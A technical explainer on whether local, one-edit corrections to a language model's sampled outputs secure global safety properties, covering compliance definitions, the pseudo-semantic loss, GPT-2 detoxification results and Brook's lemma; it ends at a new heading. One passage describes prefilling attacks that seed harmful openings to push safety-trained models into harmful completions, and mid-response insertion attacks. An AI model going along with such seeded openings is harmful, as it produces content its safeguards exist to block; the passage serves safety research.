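# When local corrections around a model's own outputs secure global behavioural properties

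## What is corrected locally and what is meant to hold globally

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It produces an output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and because it draws each token at random, the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. Developers often want all or nearly all of these outputs to follow a rule, such as not leaking private addresses or not giving instructions for building a weapon. Some training methods pursue this through local corrections, which involve drawing an output from the model, checking it and small edits of it against the rule, and making any violations found less probable. Whether these corrections also remove violations among outputs that never came up in training depends partly on statistics and partly on how trained models generalise. It also depends a good deal on what it means for the rule to hold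 for a whole distribution of outputs.

### The output distribution and a twenty-choice example

The output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to all complete outputs for a given prompt. No model stores this list. It computes only the probability of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the chain rule of probability supplies the rest:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

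Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output y, and every factor also depends on the prompt. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens and outputs to hundreds of positions, so nobody can inspect an output distribution directly, but a toy version can be worked out in full. Suppose an output is twenty yes/no choices. With probability 0.99, each choice is independently "yes" with probability 0.05; otherwise, each is independently "yes" with probability 0.95. Most outputs therefore contain about one "yes", and a few contain about nineteen. These two clusters are the modes of the distribution, meaning regions of similar outputs that carry substantial probability, with only improbable outputs between them. A mode's weight is its total probability, here 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Cai and Shi (2026) study distributions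 of this shape in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* and suggest code and prose as a realistic pair of modes.

An autoregressive model needs only the right next-token probabilities to produce this distribution, without a hidden random variable that picks the mode. The first choice is "yes" with probability 0.059. The probability that the next choice is also "yes" is 0.19 after one "yes", 0.76 after two, and 0.94 after three.

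A constraint is a rule that every complete output either satisfies or violates. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the test for this be deterministic and depend on nothing but the output, so a list of forbidden strings and a toxicity classifier with a fixed cut-off both qualify. The probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of all violating outputs.

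In the toy case, suppose an output violates the constraint if it has more than ten "yes" choices, as 431,910 of the 1,048,576 possible outputs do. An output from the large mode violates the constraint with a probability of about 5 in ten billion, while an output from the small mode satisfies it with a probability of about one in ninety million. The overall probability of a violation is therefore the weight of the small mode, 1%, to within a billionth.

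It is easy to sample an output from the model by drawing each token in turn, given the tokens before it. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the current model, and off-policy when it uses a fixed dataset. A thousand on-policy samples from the toy model contain about ten violations. If training then cuts the violation probability to one in ten thousand, the next thousand samples will most likely contain none.

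Two measures of distance between distributions come up constantly. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event, and on a finite set it equals half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

which is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, and it is not symmetric. Let p be the toy distribution and q the same distribution with the weight of the small mode cut from 0.01 to 0.001. The total variation distance is 0.009. With natural logarithms, KL(p‖q) is 0.014 and KL(q‖p) is 0.007. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures: the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. A small KL divergence therefore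 guarantees a small total variation distance, although the guarantee can be loose. Here a divergence of 0.014 guarantees only that the distance is below 0.084, more than nine times its real value.

### Five meanings of "the property holds globally"

The weakest claim is per-prompt compliance, which means that for a single prompt, the probability that the model's response violates the constraint is below some threshold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same probability for harmful responses. The right threshold depends on how often people use the model. If it receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. The toy model complies at a threshold of 2% and fails at 0.1%.

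Compliance across prompts is a further and more ambiguous claim, because "across" may refer to the average violation probability, the share of prompts above a threshold, or the worst prompt. If ten prompts out of 1,000 always lead to a violation and the other 990 never do, the average violation probability is 1%, but the worst-case probability is 100%. Similar prompts can also have very different violation probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes with a probability of about one in a million. The highest estimate among 25 ordinary paraphrases of that question was 19%.

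A developer might instead promise that no violating output has a probability above a stated level. This matches what Wadhwa and colleagues call verification to a tolerance, which requires classifying every complete response more probable than the tolerance. The promise is strict for short outputs but weak for long ones, because no single long text is very probable. For a model with a million equally likely outputs, the promise holds at a level of one in 100,000 even if every output is a violation. In the toy case, the most probable violation is the row of twenty "yes" choices, at 0.0036, so the promise holds at a level of 0.005 even though 1% of all outputs are violations.

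Another property, compliance from every opening, requires the model's continuation to be unlikely to end in a violation, whatever the response so far. Some openings, such as eleven "yes" choices in a row, already guarantee a violation, so a sensible version covers only openings from which the model could still comply. This property is much stronger than per-prompt compliance, as the toy model shows. Only 1% of its outputs violate. But if the first three choices are all "yes", which happens in fewer than 1% of outputs, the model goes on to violate with a probability of 98.6%, even though up to seven more "yes" choices could follow without a violation. Making violations rarer overall does not necessarily help. If training cuts the weight of the small mode a hundredfold, to 0.0001, an opening of four "yes" choices still ends in a violation 93% of the time.

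Language models show the same gap. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took chat models that almost never answered harmful requests and started their responses with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They also ran the reverse test on Llama-2-7B, a base model without safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in their benchmark, but to only 2.1% when they started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a model can reach a low violation rate on a prompt by changing little beyond its opening words.

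Qi and colleagues suggest why training on a model's own samples tends not to change what it would write after a harmful opening. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would follow one. This matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can write the first words of its response, which users of an ordinary chat window mostly cannot do. The problem also extends beyond openings. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes attacks that insert text in the middle of a response.

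Finally, closeness to a target distribution concerns all of the model's possible outputs, including compliant ones. The target is the distribution that training is meant to reach, such as the original model with violations made much rarer. Without this requirement, a toy model that always answers with twenty "no" choices would count as a complete success, even though it has lost nearly all of the original's variety. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), the target is the original model conditioned on the constraint, which removes every violating output and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

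There is a good reason for that choice. Write p for the original distribution, C for the set of compliant outputs and p_C for p conditioned on C. Any distribution q that never violates the constraint then satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_C) + log [1 / p(C)]

The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence from the original is smallest when q equals p_C. In the toy case that minimum is 0.01, and the model that always answers "no" has a divergence of 1.04.

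Closeness to the target in total variation implies per-prompt compliance. If the target violates the constraint with probability 0.001 and the model is within 0.002 of the target, the model violates the constraint with probability at most 0.003. Closeness does not imply compliance from every opening, because two distributions can be very close overall and still assign completely different probabilities to what follows an opening that is very rare under both.

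### Why anyone corrects locally

For autoregressive models, computing the exact probability of a violation is infeasible even for some simple constraints. This rules out the obvious way to secure per-prompt compliance, which is to compute that probability and train the model to reduce it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, one could look up the probability of "love" at the last position. In an autoregressive model that probability depends on all the preceding tokens, so the exact answer is a sum over all possible beginnings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of twenty tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹ such beginnings.

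A long sum is not by itself proof of difficulty, because clever bookkeeping can sometimes shorten it. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no general shortcut is likely to exist here. Their argument turns a counting problem into a language model:

1. Take a logical formula in m true/false variables, such as "(a or b) and c", which has three.
2. Build a model whose first m tokens are random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The bits spell out one assignment of truth values to the variables.
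3. At the next position, let the model check the formula against those bits, which is quick for any single assignment. If the formula is true, the model writes its end marker. Otherwise it writes a filler token first and the end marker after it.
4. Impose the constraint that the output has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker.

An output meets the constraint exactly when its bits make the formula true, so the probability of compliance is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. For "(a or b) and c", three of the eight assignments satisfy it, so the probability is 3/8. A method that computed this probability exactly for every such model could also be used to count the satisfying assignments of every formula. That counting problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No efficient method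 is known, and few computer scientists expect one.

Every next-token probability in this construction is easy to compute, and the constraint is only a length limit. The difficulty comes from the model, because a late token can depend on all the earlier ones at once. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) separates two possible sources of hardness, the constraint and the distribution. A rule about how many of n choices are "yes" has an enormous number of solutions, but when the choices are independent, the solutions' probabilities can be added up in about n² steps by reusing partial sums. When tokens can depend on each other in arbitrary ways, the partial sums can no longer be reused like this.

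The exact probability is still easy to compute in some cases. A rule about the first few tokens needs no look-ahead, as Pachet and Roy point out, and simple models that summarise the past in a small, fixed number of states allow exact calculation for many rules. The toy distribution is also easy because it is a mixture of two independent cases. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that any particular trained model is intractable, but it does mean that a training method for language models in general cannot count on having the exact probability.

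Approximation helps less than one might hope. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that even approximating the number of satisfying assignments is intractable for most of the restricted classes of formulas in that study. Sampling does give a serviceable estimate when violations are common: ten thousand samples from the toy model would put its violation rate at 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. For a violation with a probability of one in a million, the same ten thousand samples would almost certainly show nothing at all. (Better estimators for rare violations exist, but they bring costs and assumptions of their own.)

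Examining a small region closely remains feasible. The one-edit neighbourhood of an output consists of all sequences that differ from it in exactly one token. For a row of twenty yes/no choices, that is twenty sequences. For a hundred-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about five million, which takes a lot of computation but is a tiny fraction of the 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck use the model to score the neighbourhood of a sampled output, then use the scores to build a pseudo-semantic loss, which penalises violations near the sample. Because the samples come from the current model, the corrections concentrate over many updates where the model puts most of its probability.

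For the toy model, though, that is the wrong place to look. Changing one choice moves the number of "yes" choices by exactly one, so a single edit can turn a compliant output into a violation only if the output already has exactly ten. The model produces such an output about once in 93 million draws. About 98% of the outputs in the large mode have three or fewer, so they are at least eight edits from the nearest violation. All twenty neighbours of a typical compliant sample comply, so a correction computed there penalises nothing. One sample in a hundred falls in the small mode and typically has nineteen "yes" choices. It violates the constraint, but so do all of its neighbours, and the nearest compliant output is nine edits away.

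## Penalising violations in the one-edit neighbourhood of a sample

The pseudo-semantic loss takes into account somewhat more than the twenty neighbours of an output in the toy model. Ahmed and colleagues use the scores of the one-edit neighbourhood to build a probability distribution over all outputs, including distant ones, and penalise violations in that distribution. The loss in the toy model therefore depends on the violating mode, but this does not make the published training procedure shrink that mode.

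### From a sampled output to a loss

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Sample an output y from the current model.
2. For every position in y and every token in the vocabulary, make a copy of y with that token in that position. An output of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens give n × V copies.
3. Run the model on every copy to get its probability as a complete output.
4. At each position, divide the probability of each copy by the total for the V copies made at that position. The results are the one-token conditionals: the probability of each token there, given all the other tokens of y, before and after it.
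5. Treat the positions as independent, and assign to any output z the product of the conditionals of its tokens.
6. Add up these products over all outputs z that satisfy the constraint.
7. Take minus the logarithm of the sum. This is the loss.

Write y₋ᵢ for y without its i-th token, and C for the set of compliant outputs, as before. Step 5 then defines a local distribution centred on y,

q_y(z) = p(z₁ | y₋₁) × … × p(zₙ | y₋ₙ)

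and step 6 gives its compliance probability, s(y) = q_y(C), which can be called the local score of y.

Step 3 takes most of the computation because it requires running the model on the full text with each candidate in place and comparing the results. Next-token probabilities alone would not be enough, since they depend only on the preceding tokens. For example, many words could plausibly follow "She moved to", so "New" gets a modest probability there, but it is almost certain once we know that the next word is "York".

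Pseudolikelihood replaces an output's true probability with the product of its one-token conditionals. Ordinary pseudolikelihood evaluates each output with its own conditionals, so adding up the probabilities of the compliant outputs would require a new set of conditionals for each one. Ahmed and colleagues instead always take the context from the sample y, so a single table of n × V numbers serves for all outputs. The tokens are also independent under q_y, so the bookkeeping shortcuts that the original autoregressive model ruled out can be used again.

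A logical circuit does that bookkeeping by representing the constraint as a diagram of AND and OR nodes. Each AND node joins conditions on different tokens, so their probabilities multiply, and the branches of each OR node exclude one another, so their probabilities add. For the toy constraint, the circuit can go through the twenty choices in order and track only how many have been "yes" so far, so a few hundred nodes replace a sum over 616,666 compliant outputs. Not every constraint has such a small circuit. A circuit's size depends on the order in which it takes the variables, the gap between a good order and a bad one can be exponential, and finding the best order is hard. Ahmed and colleagues used an existing compiler that searches for a good order by rules of thumb.

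### A circuit with three variables

In Ahmed (2024), *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a doctoral dissertation, there is an example small enough to check by hand. An output consists of three yes/no labels: cat, dog and animal. The constraint is that anything labelled a cat or a dog must also be labelled an animal. The sampled output has "yes" for all three, and the model assigns these probabilities to the sample and its three neighbours:

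| Cat | Dog | Animal | Probability | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.13 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.15 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.21 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.16 | no |

The conditional probability of "cat", given that the other two labels are "yes", is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.15), or 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.38 for "dog" and 0.45 for "animal".

The circuit first branches on "animal". If that label is "yes", which has probability 0.45, the constraint holds whatever the other labels are. If it is "no", with probability 0.55, the constraint holds only when "cat" and "dog" are both "no" as well. The local score is therefore

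0.45 + 0.55 × 0.54 × 0.62 = 0.63

and the loss is 0.46. (The diagram in the dissertation has 0.71 at this point, which does not follow from its own conditionals.)

The model scored four of the eight possible outputs here, but the local distribution covers all eight. The output with "no" for every label is three edits from the sample. The model never scored it, but it receives 0.54 × 0.62 × 0.55, or 0.18, of the local probability. About 60% of the local probability is on outputs two or three edits away and is extrapolated from single edits.

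This extrapolation need not agree with the model. The four outputs in the table have a total probability of 0.65, of which 0.49 is compliant. How the other four share the remaining 0.35 is unknown, so the model's real probability of compliance could lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.84.

### Two ways to raise the local score

In the toy model, the extrapolation is very accurate within a mode. Around a typical output of the large mode, each choice has a conditional probability of 0.05 of being "yes", the same as in the mode itself, and the local score is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ below 1. Around an output with nineteen "yes" choices, that probability is 0.95 for each choice, and the local score is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

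Ahmed and colleagues define the loss as the negative logarithm of the average local score. In the toy model that average is 0.99, so the loss is 0.010, nearly all of it due to the violating mode. Their algorithm instead draws one sample and takes the negative logarithm of that sample's score. The resulting loss is almost zero for 99 samples in 100 and 18.3 for the other, an average of 0.18. Under either formula, the loss would fall if the violating mode lost weight.

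Whether training takes that route depends on the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The parameters affect the average local score in two ways, because they determine the conditionals around each output and also how often the model produces that output. The average is the sum of p(y) s(y) over all outputs, so the product rule of calculus splits its gradient in two:

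∇ E[s(y)] = E[∇ s(y)] + E[s(y) ∇ log p(y)]

Here E is the average over outputs sampled from the model. The local term, E[∇ s(y)], holds the samples fixed and changes the conditionals around each of them. The sampling term, E[s(y) ∇ log p(y)], holds the local scores fixed and moves probability from outputs with low scores to outputs with high ones.

The published algorithm contains only the local term. It draws an output, scores the edited copies, and differentiates those scores. Ordinary automatic differentiation can't differentiate through a draw of discrete tokens, so the gradient would include the sampling term only if the algorithm added it explicitly, as policy-gradient methods do.

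The omission is serious for the toy model. Suppose training could adjust only the weight of the small mode. Raising this weight by 0.001 lowers the average local score by 0.001, and the sampling term accounts for all but about one ten-millionth of that change. The local term is so small because the weight cancels out of the one-token conditionals. The weight is a factor in the probability of an output in the small mode and in the probabilities of its neighbours, and each conditional divides one of these probabilities by their sum. If the weight fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the conditionals around an output with nineteen "yes" choices would still be 0.95, to more than fifteen decimal places.

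The cancellation fails only between the modes. The local term's small contribution comes almost entirely from outputs with exactly eleven "yes" choices, which the model produces about once in 420 million draws. Taking the logarithm sample by sample does not fix this. The average loss then rises with the weight of the small mode at a rate of about 18, but the local term contributes less than 0.00001 to that rate. This is a first example of mode blindness, in which a local objective is insensitive to errors in mode weights.

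The local term can still reduce violations by changing what the small mode contains. Let b be the probability that a choice in the small mode is "yes", currently 0.95. Around a sample with nineteen "yes" choices, the algorithm's loss rises with b at a rate of about 190, so each such sample pushes b down strongly. If training lowered b to 0.5, the small mode would keep its weight of 1%, but only 41% of its outputs would violate the constraint, and the overall violation rate would drop from 1% to about 0.4%. This would improve per-prompt compliance but move the model away from the target distribution, in which the small mode is rarer but otherwise unchanged. If the large mode were prose and the small mode code, the model would produce text from the small mode as often as before, but that text would no longer be code.

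This push exists only because the algorithm takes the logarithm for each sample separately. The definition averages before taking the logarithm, so a violating sample counts in proportion to the slope of its own tiny score, and the push on b is nearly a hundred million times smaller. The algorithm's shortcut therefore matters more than one would expect from a difference between 0.010 and 0.18.

A neural network uses the same parameters for mode weights and mode contents, so an update meant to change the conditionals around one text may also make that whole kind of text rarer or more common. The toy calculation cannot predict the size or even the direction of this side effect of the local term. How much the loss achieves in a real network has to be measured.

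### Sudoku grids and shortest paths

Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks in 2023, with models that are tiny by present standards. For Sudoku they used 10,000 puzzles with ten empty cells each, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A small recurrent network filled in the grid one cell at a time. The constraint required the digits in each row, column and three-by-three square to be different. The network solved 22.4% of the test puzzles without the loss and 28.2% with it. A convolutional network that predicted all the cells independently solved 16.8% without a constraint loss and 22.1% with an older kind.

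Sudoku suits a local method when a grid contains a single wrong digit. The solution is then one edit away, so the local distribution around the grid gives it some probability, which the loss can increase directly. Grids with several wrong digits are harder because the loss has to favour each correction while the other errors remain. The result is not unique to this loss. Ahmed reports 28.0% on the same puzzles for the convolutional network trained with semantic strengthening, a method that starts by treating the parts of a constraint as independent and gradually joins those that depend most on each other.

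The second task used 10,000 maps from the video game Warcraft II, each divided into a twelve-by-twelve grid. The network had to find the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right, without being told the weight of each kind of terrain. It output the path one step at a time, and the constraint was that the steps form a valid path.

| Training | Valid path | Cheapest path |
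|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| Recurrent network with the pseudo-semantic loss | 79.0% | 66.0% |

The loss is meant to make paths valid, but here it cut the share of invalid paths by only about a tenth, from 23.4% to 21.0%. The share of minimum-cost paths improved more, although the constraint doesn't involve cost.

Both experiments counted how many test inputs received a correct or valid answer, and neither examined output distributions. This count is closer to a measure of average compliance across prompts than to a measure of closeness to a target. The networks also learned from known solutions while they trained with the loss. This changes the probabilities of complete outputs, so the improvements do not show the effect of the local term alone.

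### Making GPT-2 less toxic

The third task was closer to current safety training. The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the constraint barred a list of slurs and swear words from its output. Ahmed and colleagues measured success by a different, broader standard, the toxicity of the model's output. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of almost 100,000 text openings, had the model continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

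Their baseline, SGEAT, fine-tunes GPT-2 on its own less toxic writing. They generated 100,000 texts without prompts and trained the model on the half that Perspective API rated least toxic. To test the pseudo-semantic loss, they did the same and also applied the loss to the toxic texts that the baseline discards.

| Model | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts | All prompts, listed words blocked | Perplexity |
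|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 67.27% | 27.92% | 25.85 |
| Baseline | 14.05% | 35.72% | 10.73% | 28.72 |
| Baseline with the loss | 9.80% | 20.07% | 9.20% | 28.14 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Without any blocking, both kinds of training raised GPT-2's perplexity slightly, though the loss raised it a little less than the baseline did. Most of the benefit came on toxic prompts, and on nontoxic ones the toxicity probability fell only from 7.99% to 6.93%.

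Blocking sets the probability of every listed word to zero while the model writes, which enforces the constraint perfectly. Applied to plain GPT-2, it lowered the toxicity probability only from 34% to 28%, so the great majority of the prompts that produced toxic text did so even without the listed words. The model trained with the loss scored 9.80% without blocking, lower than the baseline's 10.73% with blocking. At least by this classifier's measure, the correction therefore generalised beyond its constraint and reduced toxicity that the word list does not cover.

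Ahmed and colleagues also published five prompts with a continuation from each model, and these show both narrow and broad changes. In one, the baseline wrote a swear word after "talking" and the model with the loss wrote "dirty", but the rest of the two continuations was almost identical. The toxicity score fell from 0.786 to 0.378. In another, the model with the loss dropped the sexual content of the original continuation and described an ordinary scene at home. In another, its continuation scored slightly worse than plain GPT-2's. Five examples are too few to establish how common each pattern is.

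The loss is defined on fresh samples from the current model, but in this task it used stored texts. GPT-2 generated the toxic texts before fine-tuning, and they stayed the same as the model changed. Because training involved no sampling, a sampling term had nothing to act on. Probability moved between whole texts mainly through the other half of the procedure, which raised the probability of the less toxic texts. That step alone reduced the toxicity probability from 34% to 14%.

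Ahmed and colleagues say they use toxic texts because small edits of a toxic sentence tend to be toxic too, and those are the outputs to penalise. Toxic texts have a further advantage when the constraint is a word list. If a sentence contains a single listed word, replacing that word makes the sentence compliant, so the nearest compliant output is one edit away, compared with nine in the toy model. The local term can then make other words more probable in that position. This makes a word list an easy constraint for a one-edit method, so success with it is weaker evidence of how the method handles violations spread over a whole output, such as a coherent set of dangerous instructions.

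Two other details limit what the comparison can prove. First, no model was trained to lower the probability of whole toxic texts, so part of the improvement may come from using toxic examples at all, whatever the loss. Second, the full calculation required too much compute, so at each position Ahmed and colleagues used only the ten most probable harmless tokens and the 470 most probable tokens that might belong to a listed word. Leaving out the other harmless tokens tends to make listed words look more likely than they are, so the loss used in training was a rougher approximation than the one they defined.

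### How faithful the local distribution is

Ahmed and colleagues also compared the local distribution with GPT-2 around a sample. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, was 80.89 bits for GPT-2 and averaged 35.08 bits for the local distribution. An entropy of 35.08 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 36 billion outputs, and each additional bit doubles that number, so the local distribution is much more concentrated than GPT-2, as intended. Its KL divergence from GPT-2 near the sample averaged 4.8 bits, which Ahmed and colleagues take as a sign of high fidelity.

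That divergence is KL(q_y‖p), which penalises q_y for putting probability where the model puts little, but hardly penalises it for missing regions where the model puts a good deal. In the toy model, the local distribution around an output in the large mode ignores the small mode almost completely, yet its divergence from the full distribution is only 0.014 bits. Around an output in the small mode the divergence is 6.6 bits, and the average over samples is 0.08 bits. The approximation would therefore look nearly perfect by this test, even though the local term cannot adjust the mode weights in this model. The test can show whether extrapolating from single edits produces plausible text nearby, but not whether training with the loss would correct the balance between distant kinds of text.

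### Later uses and classical relatives

Researchers soon used the same local distribution in methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced locally constrained resampling, which uses the distribution to propose compliant outputs and then reweights them by the model's own probabilities.

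In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues use it to steer a model one token at a time towards properties that a word list can't capture, such as politeness or a positive tone. A trained classifier scores text for the property. For each likely next token, the method drafts a possible continuation using a second model that fills in blanks, and builds the local distribution around that draft. Running the classifier on every nearby text would take far too long, so the method runs it once, on the draft, and uses its gradient to estimate how the score would change across the neighbourhood. It then raises or lowers the probability of the next token based on the estimated chance that the finished text will have the property. In their experiments on toxicity, sentiment and topic, the outputs met the constraint with a probability above 95%.

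Steering of this kind can change mode weights. In the toy model, an output complies with probability 0.84 if it starts with "yes" and 0.9995 if it starts with "no". Multiplying the two next-token probabilities by these figures and rescaling them lowers the chance of a first "yes" from 0.059 to 0.05, its chance in the large mode alone. Repeating this for every token with exact compliance probabilities would remove the violations entirely. The method has to estimate these probabilities from a few drafts, but each draft follows from a particular next token and so provides information about the mode that token leads to. The local term of the pseudo-semantic loss has no comparable source of information.

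Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what guarantees the loss offers in general. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Deep Generative Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023), a version of the paper with a slightly different title, relates the loss in its abstract to the classical methods of consistent pseudolikelihood learning, contrastive divergence and "hogwild" Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling explores a distribution by redrawing one variable at a time from its conditional given all the others, and the hogwild version redraws many at once without waiting for the others to update. Drawing an output from q_y amounts to one hogwild round in which every token is redrawn given the original values of the other tokens in y. Starting from a typical output in the toy model's large mode, one round ends in a violation about five times in ten billion.

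## When one-token conditionals determine the whole distribution

Local methods rest on a theorem that if every output has positive probability, the one-token conditionals determine the whole output distribution, including the weight of each mode. The theorem requires the conditionals in every context, but a few samples supply only some of them.

### Brook's lemma

Statisticians call the key step Brook's lemma. Brook (1964), in *On the distinction between the conditional probability and the joint probability approaches*, studied systems in which each variable depends on its neighbours. Julian Besag used the lemma in 1974 to show that the conditionals determine the distribution. For two outputs x and y of n tokens, it states that p(x) / p(y) is the product, over i = 1 to n, of

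p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₊₁, …, yₙ) / p(yᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₊₁, …, yₙ)

In words, start at y and replace its tokens with those of x, one at a time from left to right. At each step, divide the conditional probability of the new token by that of the old one, then multiply the n ratios.

Yu, in *Markov Random Fields*, a set of lecture slides, leaves the proof as an exercise, and it is short. With three tokens,

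p(x₁x₂x₃) / p(y₁y₂y₃) = [p(x₁y₂y₃) / p(y₁y₂y₃)] × [p(x₁x₂y₃) / p(x₁y₂y₃)] × [p(x₁x₂x₃) / p(x₁x₂y₃)]

because the intermediate probabilities cancel, provided that none of them is zero. The two outputs in each bracket differ in one token. In the first bracket, divide the top and the bottom by the total probability of all outputs that end in y₂y₃. The top becomes p(x₁ | y₂, y₃) and the bottom p(y₁ | y₂, y₃), which are one-token conditionals. The other brackets work the same way, and so do longer outputs.

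For a numerical case, take three yes/no choices, write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let the probabilities be:

| Output | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The path from 000 to 111 through 100 and 110 uses three conditionals. The first choice is "yes" with probability 0.2 when the other two are "no". The second is "yes" with probability 1/3 when the first is "yes" and the third is "no". The third is "yes" with probability 0.8 when the first two are "yes". The ratios of "yes" to "no" are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 4. Their product is 1/2, which matches the ratio of the probability of 111 to that of 000, 0.20 / 0.40. The path through 010 and 011 has ratios of 1/8, 1 and 4, which give the same product.

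Someone who knew only the conditionals could compute the ratio of every output's probability to that of 000 in this way. The eight ratios, including 1 for 000 itself, add up to 2.5, so 000 has probability 1/2.5, or 0.4, and multiplying each ratio by 0.4 gives the other probabilities. This takes seven independent ratios. In the cat, dog and animal example, the conditionals around the one sample supply only three, so they left the split among the four unscored outputs undetermined.

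The lemma also recovers the mode weights of the twenty-choice model. On the path from twenty "no" choices to twenty "yes" choices, each of the first ten steps multiplies the probability by about 1/19. The eleventh step multiplies it by 0.24, the twelfth by 14.9, and each of the last eight by about 19. The product is 1/99, the ratio of the two weights. If the small mode had a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the eleventh factor would be 0.055 and the twelfth 0.71, while the others would hardly change. So almost all the information about the weights is in the conditionals between the modes, around outputs with ten, eleven or twelve "yes" choices. The model produces such an output about once in 25 million draws.

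### Outputs that no path of edits connects

Suppose an output consists of two binary tokens and only 00 and 11 are possible, with probabilities w and 1 − w. Each token then determines the other, so every one-token conditional is 0 or 1 for any w strictly between 0 and 1. Weights of 0.99 and 0.5 produce identical conditionals, so no method that uses only conditionals can distinguish them. Brook's lemma does not apply because every path from 00 to 11 that changes one token at a time passes through 01 or 10, which both have probability zero.

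Besag's theorem excludes this case by assuming positivity, which requires that tokens able to occur individually at their positions can also occur together. This condition is stronger than the theorem needs. If 00, 01 and 11 have positive probability and 10 does not, positivity fails, but the conditionals still determine all three probabilities because 00 can be changed to 11 one token at a time through 01.

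Yao, Chen and Wang (2014), in *On compatibility of discrete full conditional distributions*, give the exact condition. The conditionals determine the whole distribution if and only if every possible output can be reached from every other by changing one token at a time, passing only through possible outputs. The conditionals fix the ratio of probabilities between any two possible outputs that differ in a single token, and these ratios multiply along a sequence of changes. If the outputs fall into separate groups with no such sequence between them, the conditionals fix the proportions within each group but leave the groups' total weights undetermined.

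When the compliant outputs form one group and the violating outputs another, the one-token conditionals are consistent with any violation rate strictly between 0 and 100%. The toy model comes close to this case, because every path from a compliant output to a violating one passes through an output with exactly ten "yes" choices, and the model almost never produces such outputs.

Text has similar gaps. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a colleague's home address, and the model might answer "I cannot give out her address" or "She lives at 14 Elm Road". Each answer has six words, which we can treat as tokens. Replacing them from left to right first gives "She cannot give out her address", which is grammatical. Next come "She lives give out her address", "She lives at out her address", "She lives at 14 her address" and "She lives at 14 Elm address", none of which a competent model would write.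 A longer sequence of edits through other wordings might work better, but every intermediate step would have to be a plausible answer to the question. Changing 14 Elm Road to 15 Elm Road takes only one edit, so a single conditional fixes the relative probability of those two leaks.

Counting edits by position makes this harder. Adding "Sorry" to the front of an answer shifts every later token by one, so two answers that look almost the same to a reader can be many edits apart.

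In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) observed barriers of this kind in BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks. They repeatedly blanked out one random token of a text and redrew it from BERT's prediction. In 30 runs of 10,000 steps each, they found 17 places where the process got stuck, for 671 steps on average. One was the sentence "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar", in which every word was BERT's first choice given all the others.

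An ordinary language model technically satisfies positivity, because the last step of its calculation gives every token a probability above zero. The garbled sentences about Elm Road then have tiny probabilities, and the conditionals determine the ratio between the refusal and the leak. But the ratio depends on very small numbers, and a tenfold error in any one of them makes the ratio wrong by a factor of ten. A quantity called the approximate tensorisation constant bounds how far small local errors can grow. Positivity fails if a developer uses the common setting that discards the least probable tokens before each draw.

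### Learning a distribution from samples

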